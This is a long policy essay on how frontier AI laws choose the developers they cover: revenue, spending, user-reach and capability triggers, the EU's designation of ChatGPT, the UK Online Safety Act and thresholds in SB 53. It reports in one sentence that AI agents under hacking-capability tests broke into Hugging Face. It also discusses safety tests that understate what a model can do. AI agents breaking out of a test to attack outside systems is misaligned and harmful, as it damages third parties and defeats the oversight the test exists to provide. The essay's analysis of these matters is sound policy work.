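| Main duties of every frontier developer | Short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection |
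| Main extra duties of large developers | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; anonymous reporting channel | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; ownership disclosure; share of the regulator's costs | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; anonymous reporting channel; ownership disclosure; share of the regulator's costs; annual outside audit |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

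Because the triggers are the same, a developer can work out its status once for all three states. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, though this limit probably makes little difference for a model offered over the internet. The law also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

In New York a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The New York Legislature's text of the amendment requires a privately held developer to name every owner of at least 5%, while a publicly traded one need only name owners of at least 50%. Large developers also share the cost of the state office that administers the law. Each is likely to pay less if more developers share that cost, so each has a small financial interest in a threshold that also covers its competitors.

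Illinois requires annual audits only of large developers, beginning in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* required the auditor to assess whether the developer had appointed senior staff to implement the framework and given them enough authority, which comes close to requiring a responsible officer.

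### Spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law based on spending. A "covered frontier developer" would be anyone who spent over $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend more than that in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on "extensive, diverse datasets". The work must also have the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's.

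This definition depends on the purpose of the research, so a company could spend $1 billion on self-driving cars or film recommendations without coming under the law. The definition would also cover a developer that planned to spend enough in its first year, before it had revenue or a previous year's accounts. A regulator would have to ask for budgets to check this, and a dishonest developer could budget $990 million and then overspend. That would delay its duties by at most a year, because its actual spending would bring it under the law the following January.

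The sample wording does not mention affiliates. Copying the affiliate clause from SB 53 would be a simpler way to stop a group from splitting its research among several companies than relying on general legal doctrines. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording only as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could change the amount, count only compute spending, or combine several tests. They expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models.

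In July 2025, Anthropic proposed limiting transparency duties to the largest developers in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual spending of around $1 billion on research and development or capital investment. It asked start-ups to comment on these figures. Anthropic's own revenue was already well above the revenue threshold, so the proposed duties would apply to it.

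A company that asks for regulation may still benefit from it. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so it would have had relatively little to do to comply, while competitors that had published less would have had more. But the thresholds would have exempted start-ups that might later compete with it, which a company trying to keep them out would not ask for. The proposal's more useful feature is that it would cover a company that met either the revenue or the spending threshold, so a laboratory with plenty of money and no customers would come under the rule. The committee's July amendments to SB 53 used the same revenue figure but included no spending test.

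### The case for a size test, and the 9,100 companies

The best argument for a size test is that many of these duties cost about the same for small and large companies. If writing a framework, testing models against it and hiring an auditor cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 25% for one earning $20 million. A law that ignored this could protect established developers from new competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold saves regulators' time, since few officials understand frontier AI well enough to supervise it.

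*More on SB 53*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, accepts that there is a practical case for exempting small developers but argues that a developer's income is irrelevant if lawmakers are worried about what powerful models can do. A model above the compute threshold "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The author thinks that the risks are small and that SB 53 costs too much for companies of every size, but the argument does not depend on either view.

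I think this objection is correct about the risk, and a small developer may even be more dangerous if it has fewer people to test its models.

The revenue threshold matters less for duties that SB 53 places on both tiers, such as incident reporting. Exempting smaller developers from the framework duty is harder to defend, since a start-up below the threshold can release a frontier model without telling the public how it would recognise a dangerous one. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by asking smaller developers for a shorter framework and setting their penalties in proportion to revenue.

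The article's other main complaint is that the $500 million test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. It cites an estimate from the NAICS Association, a business-data company, that about 9,100 US companies had sales above that figure in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers, and concludes that the law could apply to thousands of companies.

But a company has to meet both conditions, and hardly any of the 9,100 have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems. Even if all ten met both conditions, they would make up about 0.1% of the 9,100. The 9,100 are the companies that would take on the full set of duties immediately if they began a large enough training run. A bank that began one would be spending tens of millions of dollars on computing alone, so the cost of a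 safety framework would probably not determine whether it went ahead. The article itself predicts that such companies will license models from specialist developers instead.

This answer depends on how the Act treats companies that modify other developers' models. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a freely downloadable model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A reader commenting below the article asks why the original training run would not count towards the retailer's total, since the Act counts both original training and later changes. If it did, many more of the 9,100 companies could become large frontier developers. The article's reading, that the retailer has no duties, seems better because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". One clarifying sentence in the Act would have removed the doubt.

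The article also points out that size thresholds can reward large companies for outsourcing regulated work to small ones. Under SB 53, a large company could do this by paying an independent start-up to train a frontier model for it. The large company would not be the developer, and the start-up would not count as large unless one controlled the other. The affiliate clause covers ownership and other forms of control, but an ordinary contract between independent companies may not amount to control.

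### How firms behave near a threshold

French labour law gives good evidence of how companies react to a size threshold. A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow stricter procedures for large redundancies. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

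They used a model in which better managers run larger firms, and estimated that the rules must have been as costly as a tax of about 2.3% on labour to produce this pattern. Some firms stayed small to avoid that cost, so workers who could have been more productive in larger firms did not move there. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP if French wages adjust only partly, but 0.1% if they can fall freely. The evidence for the clustering is therefore much firmer than the estimate of the total loss.

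A frontier developer is unlikely to stay below the threshold the way some French firms do by stopping at 49 workers. Refusing to hire one more person costs a small manufacturer little, but a developer that held its revenue at $499 million would have to turn away customers worth far more than the cost of a safety framework. It might still delay a large contract from December to January, because the test uses calendar-year revenue. If that kept the year's revenue just below $500 million, the developer would postpone the heavier duties by a year.

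### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows the opposite danger, of setting the threshold too high. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on US banks with at least $50 billion of assets. These included stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many of the rules for banks between those two sizes.

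Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 and more than $211 billion two years later. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. In a review published the following month and led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve found that under the earlier rules the bank would have faced stress tests sooner and tougher liquidity requirements, which make banks hold assets they can sell quickly. Staff estimated that in December 2022 it would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets those rules required.

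The bank's rapid growth made the problem worse. Regulators averaged its assets over four quarters to decide which rules applied, then gave it time to adjust, so its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024, about three years after its assets crossed $100 billion.

The higher threshold was only one of several causes. Barr's review blamed the bank's managers and board for failing to manage basic risks, and supervisors for acting too slowly on the weaknesses they found. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, because rising interest rates caused its losses and the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time mostly assumed falling rates. The bank had a board risk committee throughout, but no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Even when a company is above a threshold, the people responsible for a duty may carry it out badly.

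### When a fast-growing laboratory becomes covered

An AI developer can grow much faster than a bank, so a test based on last year's revenue may leave a longer gap before duties apply. For example, a hypothetical independent laboratory could begin training its first model above 10^26 operations in March 2028 and release it that October.

| Year | Revenue | AI research and development spending |
|---|---|---|
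| 2027 | None | $400 million |
| 2028 | $60 million | $1.3 billion |
| 2029 | $400 million | $2.5 billion |
| 2030 | $1.5 billion | $4 billion |

Under SB 53 the laboratory becomes a frontier developer in March 2028, when training starts. Its revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2030, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2031. For almost three years it can train and release frontier models without publishing a safety framework. Illinois would first require it to hire an auditor on about 1 April 2031, 90 days after it first counted as large.

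Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, the law would cover the laboratory from the start of 2028 if it already planned to spend $1.3 billion that year. Without the clause about planned spending, coverage would begin on 1 January 2029. If California instead lowered its revenue threshold by four-fifths, to $100 million, the laboratory would first exceed it in 2029 and become large in January 2030. That would bring the heavier duties forward by one year, compared with three years for switching to planned spending.

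Lawmakers who prefer revenue as the trigger could measure it over the latest four quarters instead of the previous calendar year. If the laboratory's sales grew steadily, its four-quarter revenue would pass $500 million in the spring of 2030, about nine months before the California test took effect. Using four quarters would also make it pointless to move a contract from December to January.

Ownership could change the date even more. If a company with $10 billion of revenue controlled the same laboratory, the laboratory would count as large under SB 53 from March 2028, even with the same models and staff.

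A spending test can also miss developers that a revenue test catches. A company that spent $300 million a year on research and earned $800 million from its models would be large under SB 53 but would not reach the $1 billion spending threshold. A law that accepted either measure, as Anthropic proposed, would cover both companies.

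## The number of people reached as the trigger

Neither revenue nor research spending measures how many people a developer's systems affect. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) note in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT had over 100 million users within months of its release in November 2022. OpenAI's annual revenue was then far below the $500 million at which California's heaviest duties apply. A trigger based on the number of people reached could in principle have covered OpenAI much sooner. Several governments already use such triggers, though mostly for duties other than board oversight.

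### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services such as social networks, shops and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that lawmakers expected services of this size to cause risks different in scope and impact from those of smaller ones. The Commission must adjust the figure if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level.

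Companies count their own users and must publish the average number of monthly "active recipients" for each platform or search engine every six months. The Commission can ask how they reached the figure. For a search engine, an active recipient is someone who submits a query and sees the results. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) say that a person who uses both the app and the website should count once, but they do not require companies to track individuals to ensure this. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission publishes the companies' numbers without endorsing their methods.

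On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI's published figures cover only users of ChatGPT's search feature. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page.

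| Count up to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with designation, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The company must assess and reduce the risk that its service spreads illegal content or harms minors, users' mental and physical health, fundamental rights, elections or public security. It must also pay for an independent audit every year, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

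Article 41 of the Act comes closest to a safety-governance duty. It requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations. The senior manager who heads it reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. The management body must itself review the company's risk policies at least once a year. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

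It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that only some of its European users use search, and that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. They think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The Commission has distinguished between functions in other cases. It designated WhatsApp's public Channels feature, which had 51.7 million users. WKZO, a US radio station, reported that the private messaging service was unaffected.

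Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user. They argue that search is available to all of them, that the system determines when to search, and that a model answering from memory meets the same need as a search engine. The argument no longer affects OpenAI's designation, since search alone has about four times the required number of users. But it could determine whether a smaller rival is designated. A chatbot with 60 million European users, of whom 30 million ever trigger a search, would be very large if all users counted but exempt if only search users did.

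The uncertainty also caused a long delay. OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million on 22 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported. In February 2026 the Commission was aiming to decide by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, but it did not decide until the end of August. By contrast, it designated Shein two months after the company reported 108 million users, because Shein was clearly a marketplace and the Commission did not first have to work out how to classify it, as it did with ChatGPT. A law written for AI developers would avoid that problem, though regulators would still have to wait for companies to count their users.

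### Business users in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act normally uses training compute to identify models with "systemic risk", but Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Two of the criteria in Annex XIII concern reach. The first is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

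Reaching 10,000 business users is one of several considerations in a designation decision, along with others such as the size of the training data and the model's test results, and does not automatically trigger the duties. Bommasani and colleagues see advantages in this flexibility and in the Act's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss. A designated provider has the same duties as one above the compute threshold. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its number of users yet, so it is unclear how much weight that number will carry.

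The annex counts businesses rather than the people who depend on them, so a hospital group and a self-employed translator each count as one. The word "registered" makes the criterion easy to apply to a developer that sells access through accounts, but almost impossible to apply to one that lets anybody download its model.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses reach for a much narrower purpose. A foreign AI company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any of several tests in the Act's enforcement decree. One is an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year. The others include total revenue of at least one trillion won (roughly $700 million) and revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million). When the law took effect,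 commentators expected the tests to cover OpenAI and Google.

The representative deals with the authorities on the company's behalf, for example by submitting the results of its safety measures. Because meeting any one test is enough, a company with few Korean users but large AI sales must still appoint one. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea's legislators used reach to decide which foreign companies they most needed to be able to contact. The duty to identify and reduce a model's risks depends instead on training compute, a proxy for capability.

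Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. This is China's main test, and it sets no minimum number of users. Under rules from 2018, the phrase covers forums, chat rooms, short-video services and similar products, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people to act. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services.

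China's test concerns the reach a service could have, so officials can apply it before the service has any users. However, a company cannot calculate whether it is covered. The wording also reflects the Chinese government's interest in controlling political speech, which makes it a poor model for a law on safety.

China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, required a security assessment when a provider launched such a service and again when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Assessors were to examine how long people used the service, how old they were and how the provider responded to users in danger. The final 2026 rules may set different thresholds.

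### Why lawmakers use reach

The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes the services covered by the DSA's strictest duties as those with the widest reach and "therefore the most potential for impact". The simplest argument for this is arithmetical. If a flaw in a chatbot's behaviour seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each month, it would harm 10 people a month in a service with one million users and about 1,860 in one with 185.6 million. Repairing the same flaw prevents far more harm in the larger service, and the cost of finding it is spread over many more users.

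Misinformation may grow faster than this. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a search engine encourages people to compare several sources, while ChatGPT gives them a single coherent answer. If one system supplies that answer to a large part of the population, its mistakes and biases become widespread and harder for other people to correct. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 31% fall in visits to health information websites since June 2024 as a sign that people are already consulting chatbots instead. That figure shows that more people would receive any bad medical advice chatbots gave, but not that chatbots give worse advice than the websites did.

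A high threshold is harder to justify for emotional dependence. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had around 20 million monthly users worldwide when a Florida mother sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Even if all those users had lived in the EU, the service would have had less than half the number needed to meet the DSA's threshold. The extent of dependence varies with how people use a product and who they are, as well as how many use it. This is presumably why China's draft set such low figures for companion services.

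The harm from an outage depends even more on who the users are. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of the total, yet the crash grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. An AI model used by every ambulance dispatcher in a country might have only a few thousand users. A rule meant to prevent such failures should count critical services separately, because they would add very little to a general total.

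A reach trigger also treats companies alike however they are funded. The DSA's strictest duties apply to services run by OpenAI, which is privately funded, Google, which belongs to a listed company, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. ChatGPT would remain subject to the audit under any owner as long as it kept its users. If a duty exists because the public is exposed to a product, this is a considerable advantage over a trigger based on stock-market listing.

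### What counts as a user

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature*, while its DSA figure is a monthly count for one feature in one region. Such figures are easy to confuse. If 50 million people each use a service once a month, on days spread evenly through the month, it has 50 million monthly users, about 12 million weekly users and fewer than two million daily users. Unless the law fixes the period, a company could truthfully report a small number to its regulator and a large one to its advertisers.

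Thresholds in different countries are also hard to compare because they count users over different periods. Korea's threshold of one million daily users is about 2% of its population, while the DSA's threshold for monthly users is 10% of the EU's. But someone who uses a service every day is probably more exposed to it than someone who uses it once a month. China's draft sets its threshold at 100,000 monthly users, less than 0.01% of its population.

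Averaging adds a further delay. ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million users over the six months to March 2025, just below the DSA threshold of 45 million. The number was rising so quickly that it had almost certainly passed the threshold by the last of those months. The first published average above the threshold came in October 2025, and the duties will come into force about 15 months after the end of that average's counting period. A three-month average would have shown the growth sooner, but it would also have made services near the threshold more likely to move in and out of the regime, as already happens occasionally. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video service, in May 2025, and Roblox entered the regime only 1.6 million users above the threshold.

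#### People reached through other products

Many people use a model without visiting its developer's website. Their bank's help desk may run on it, or their phone's assistant may pass difficult questions to it. The developer usually sees a stream of requests from the bank and cannot tell whether 1,000 people or one million sent them. If a law counts only direct users, it will underestimate the reach of developers that sell mainly to businesses. If it counts everyone downstream, the bank's customers may appear in both the bank's and the developer's totals.

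The DSA sometimes deals with this by regulating the product that people see. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, xAI's model, as part of its supervision of the social network X, which already had the necessary number of users. This approach works when a single large platform contains the model, but not when the model sits inside 5,000 small products, each with far fewer than 45 million users. In that case, a law could require the developer's business customers to report their user numbers in broad bands, such as below 100,000, 100,000 to one million, and above one million. The totals would be rough but probably accurate enough to tell a widely used model from an obscure one.

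#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know who uses it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may need other ways to monitor the market. Download counts are a poor substitute because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated testing system may download it 1,000 times without serving it to anyone.

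Cloud companies that host open models know more about how much they are used, because they bill customers for using them. A regulator could collect their figures, though it would still miss people who run a model on their own machines. The trigger may also be unfair to developers of open models, who could acquire duties because strangers made a model popular after the developers could no longer withdraw it. Requiring these developers to publish test results would still make sense, but they would be unable to monitor users.

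#### Agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, weaken the link between how many people use a system and how much effect it has. A firm with 200 staff accounts might run 5,000 agents that send emails, buy goods and change software all night, but it would still count as 200 users. The DSA's recitals let companies leave automated users such as bots out of their totals. That is sensible for a social network counting its human audience, but it would leave out much of what agents do.

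An agent may also affect people who have no account, such as those who receive its emails or lose money through its mistakes. Lawmakers could also count the actions agents take outside the developer's own systems, such as payments and messages. Developers can log these actions, but there is no agreed standard for what counts as one, so for now the count would be more useful for reporting than as a threshold.

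### Small but risky services under the UK Online Safety Act

Britain has debated most thoroughly whether a rule based on reach can ignore small services. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires every service it covers, however small, to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them. The Act adds further duties for special categories of service. Category 1 services, the most heavily regulated, must among other things let adults filter out certain kinds of legal but harmful content, offer users a way to verify their identity and apply their own terms of service consistently.

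The original bill would have required a Category 1 service to have both a large number of users and certain functions. Campaigners objected that some of the most dangerous sites, including forums that encourage suicide and forums for violent extremists, had few users. In July 2023 the House of Lords voted for an amendment by Baroness Morgan, a Conservative former culture secretary, that changed "and" to "or". The government accepted the change, which allowed ministers to put a service in Category 1 because of its functions alone.

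Parliament kept the requirement that the minister, when setting the Category 1 conditions, consider how users and functions affect how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads. Ofcom, the regulator, based its advice of March 2024 on that test. It recommended including services that have more than 34 million monthly UK users, about half the population, and use a recommender system, which selects content for each user. It also recommended including services with more than seven million users if they have such a system and let people forward or reshare posts. Every route into Category 1 therefore required a minimum number of users, despite the amendment.

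Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, asked Ofcom in September 2024 how it would deal with small but risky services. Ofcom replied that it was setting up a team to supervise them. In December, Kyle laid before Parliament regulations that followed Ofcom's advice, and they came into force in February 2025. Campaigners, including bereaved families, said the government had ignored what Parliament had voted for.

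The campaigners were right that a user threshold misses dangerous services. A forum with 20,000 members can contribute to several deaths, and ideas that begin on small extremist sites often spread to larger ones. They were also right that the amendment had achieved nothing in practice. The government's best reply was that the basic duties already applied to such sites. Ofcom's first investigation of an individual service under the Act, opened in April 2025, was into a suicide forum.

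Category 1 status might not have changed a small forum devoted to suicide much, because the extra duties were designed for large general platforms. A tool that hides discussion of suicide is valuable on a general social network, but on such a forum it would hide nearly everything, and the members would not turn it on. Making the forum apply its terms of service consistently does not help if the terms permit the harmful material. Putting small sites in Category 1 would therefore have looked tougher than it was. Dealing with these forums requires enforcing the law on encouraging suicide, or a power to block the site.

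The thresholds can also cover services that pose little risk of the relevant kind. Millions of people read Wikipedia, but its editors work under rules and habits quite unlike those of a commercial social network. The Wikimedia Foundation challenged the regulations because Wikipedia might fall into Category 1, and it feared that the identity verification duties would endanger volunteer editors who need to stay anonymous. The High Court dismissed the case in August 2025, but the judge stressed that the ruling did not permit Ofcom and the government to apply the rules in a way that would seriously impede Wikipedia.

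Ofcom's codes of practice on illegal content, published in December 2024, offer a better design. Every provider should name a person accountable for compliance. Large services, meaning those with more than seven million monthly UK users, and services at significant risk of two or more kinds of illegal harm should also train staff and set out senior managers' responsibilities in writing. Only the large services need an annual review of risk management by their most senior governing body. A small but dangerous service therefore has most of the governance duties, while the annual review, which depends on having a substantial governing body, applies only to companies likely to have one.

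### Which duties suit a reach trigger

Reach is a good trigger for duties that concern what happens to users after release. A developer with tens of millions of users can detect rare harms that a small one would never see, so it makes sense to require it to look for them, report them and let outside researchers check. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes some early results. Google's latest risk assessment added the risks of users forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots and using AI to think about suicide. An outside auditor rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. These documents show that auditors can publicly contradict a company, but not yet that its users are safer. Pornhub's refusal to change suggests that a regulator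 has to enforce what auditors find.

Reach is also a suitable trigger for a duty to plan for outages, provided the law gives extra weight to hospitals, banks and other critical users. A regulator could use the Annex XIII figure of 10,000 businesses as a first filter, then check who those businesses are.

The DSA's independent compliance function shows that permanent governance duties can also be based on reach. A company rarely loses 100 million users overnight, and one whose user numbers are climbing has time to recruit. But a board risk committee or responsible officer is also supposed to deal with dangers that do not come from ordinary use. A large number of users should therefore be sufficient, but not necessary, for requiring a developer to have these arrangements.

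Reach is a poor trigger for dangerous-capability tests before release, because the model has no users yet. It is also a poor trigger for protecting model weights from theft, since a model with few users can still be worth stealing, and for controlling a developer's internal use of its systems, since a model with no outside users can still cause serious harm. Whistleblower protection has the same problem. An employee who discovers before launch that a safety test was faked needs protection that day, but the first count of users may be six months away.

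## The scale of possible harm as the trigger

A model can cause harm before it has any users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The harm came from an internal test, so it did not depend on how many people used OpenAI's products. A developer with 300 staff and nothing on sale could cause a similar accident if its models were capable enough. A trigger based on the scale of possible harm could cover that developer, but lawmakers would need a way to estimate harm before it happens.

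### A chatbot and a laboratory

Suppose a companion chatbot has 50 million users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it, for instance by a suicide it encouraged. Suppose also that a 300-person laboratory has no product but trains models that could help someone start an epidemic. Each year, its work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an event that kills one million people. Both companies and all the numbers are hypothetical.

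Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For the chatbot, this is 50 million × 1/1,000,000, or 50 deaths a year. For the laboratory, it is one million × 1/10,000, or 100 deaths a year. The laboratory's expected harm is therefore twice as high, although in almost every year it harms nobody. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) describes a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The chatbot would pass this threshold if all its users lived there, while the laboratory would fall far below it.

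Small changes in the assumptions reverse the ranking.

| Assumption | Chatbot: expected deaths a year | Laboratory: expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 100 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe kills 10,000 people, not one million | 50 | 1 |
| Chatbot's risk per user is 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 100 |
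| Chatbot's risk per user is 1 in 10 million | 5 | 100 |

With the other figures unchanged, the two companies are equally dangerous when the laboratory's yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. Experience cannot show whether the real chance is higher or lower. If ten such laboratories operated for five years without a catastrophe, a statistician could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance was below about 6%, which is more than 1,000 times as high as 1 in 20,000. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 laboratory-years without a catastrophe, and the models would change completely in that time. Experts can instead reason through the steps an attacker would have to take, but Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree on how likely severe harms from AI are.

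The chatbot's risk is easier to study, though still difficult. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 4,500 of its users would die by suicide anyway, and an extra 50 deaths would be smaller than the ordinary year-to-year variation. Investigators could at least read the conversations of people who had died, whereas they would have nothing to examine in the laboratory's case until the catastrophe happened.

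Lawmakers can avoid some of this difficulty by not ranking the two companies. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 500 separate deaths a year would fall outside that definition, even though a single accident that killed 51 people could fall within it. Maldonado defends this kind of separation and wants frontier laws to cover exceptional risks, with other laws covering harms such as discrimination and surveillance, which depend on how people use a system.

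The developer of a companion chatbot would then have duties under a law about users' safety, and the laboratory would have duties under a law about catastrophes. But the catastrophe law would still have to specify which laboratories could cause one. It could rely on tests of their models, a score based on several measurements, or a decision by a public authority.

### Dangerous capabilities

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The tests only need to establish whether the model would be of real help to an attacker, not how likely an attack is.

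Developers already use the scale of possible harm as a trigger in their own safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some of these companies have since revised their frameworks.

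OpenAI's framework had two levels. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then needed safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reached the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment. At that level OpenAI required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. A law with a similar upper level could cover an AI laboratory that has no product.

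Capability tests can also identify small models that a compute threshold misses. SB 1047 would probably have missed the small model o1-mini, but METR reports that OpenAI, in its own tests, rated it a "medium" biological risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats.

The frameworks differ on which capabilities matter and how much help a model can give before it crosses a threshold. Anthropic's threshold concerned people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model could reach Microsoft's "high" level by helping someone with a similar background, or by helping an expert with a doctorate to produce a new threat. OpenAI had a threshold for AI that improves itself, while Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

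Current laws largely let developers set their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to define them in their frameworks, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In both cases, capability affects what a developer must do only after another trigger has brought it under the rules. If lawmakers used capability to decide who was covered, they would have to write the thresholds themselves or give the job to a regulator.

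#### Who runs the test

The developer usually runs the tests, since it has the model, the computers and the staff who know how to use both. It also has reasons not to test thoroughly, because a positive result may delay a profitable release and require expensive security, on top of the legal duties that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan.

A developer can get a reassuring result from a safety test without falsifying anything. It can give the model too little time, withhold useful tools, or test a version that refuses dangerous requests and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. A busy team might do any of these without meaning to mislead anyone. Good evaluators therefore try to bring out a model's full abilities, which is called elicitation, but only seven of the 12 frameworks METR compared included a commitment to it.

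Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results. OpenAI disclosed that, before it added safeguards, its deep research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. This shows self-testing can work when the company decides what follows from the result, but it is weaker evidence about how companies would behave if the result led to a year of audits.

The simplest remedy is to base the duty to test on something other than the test's result. A law could require tests of every model above a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and treat an untested model as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. The developer would then gain nothing by avoiding the test. Outside evaluators would also help, provided they did not depend on the developer for future work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of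 General-Purpose AI models*, the report of a workshop held by the EU's AI Office, covers evaluators' qualifications and independence.

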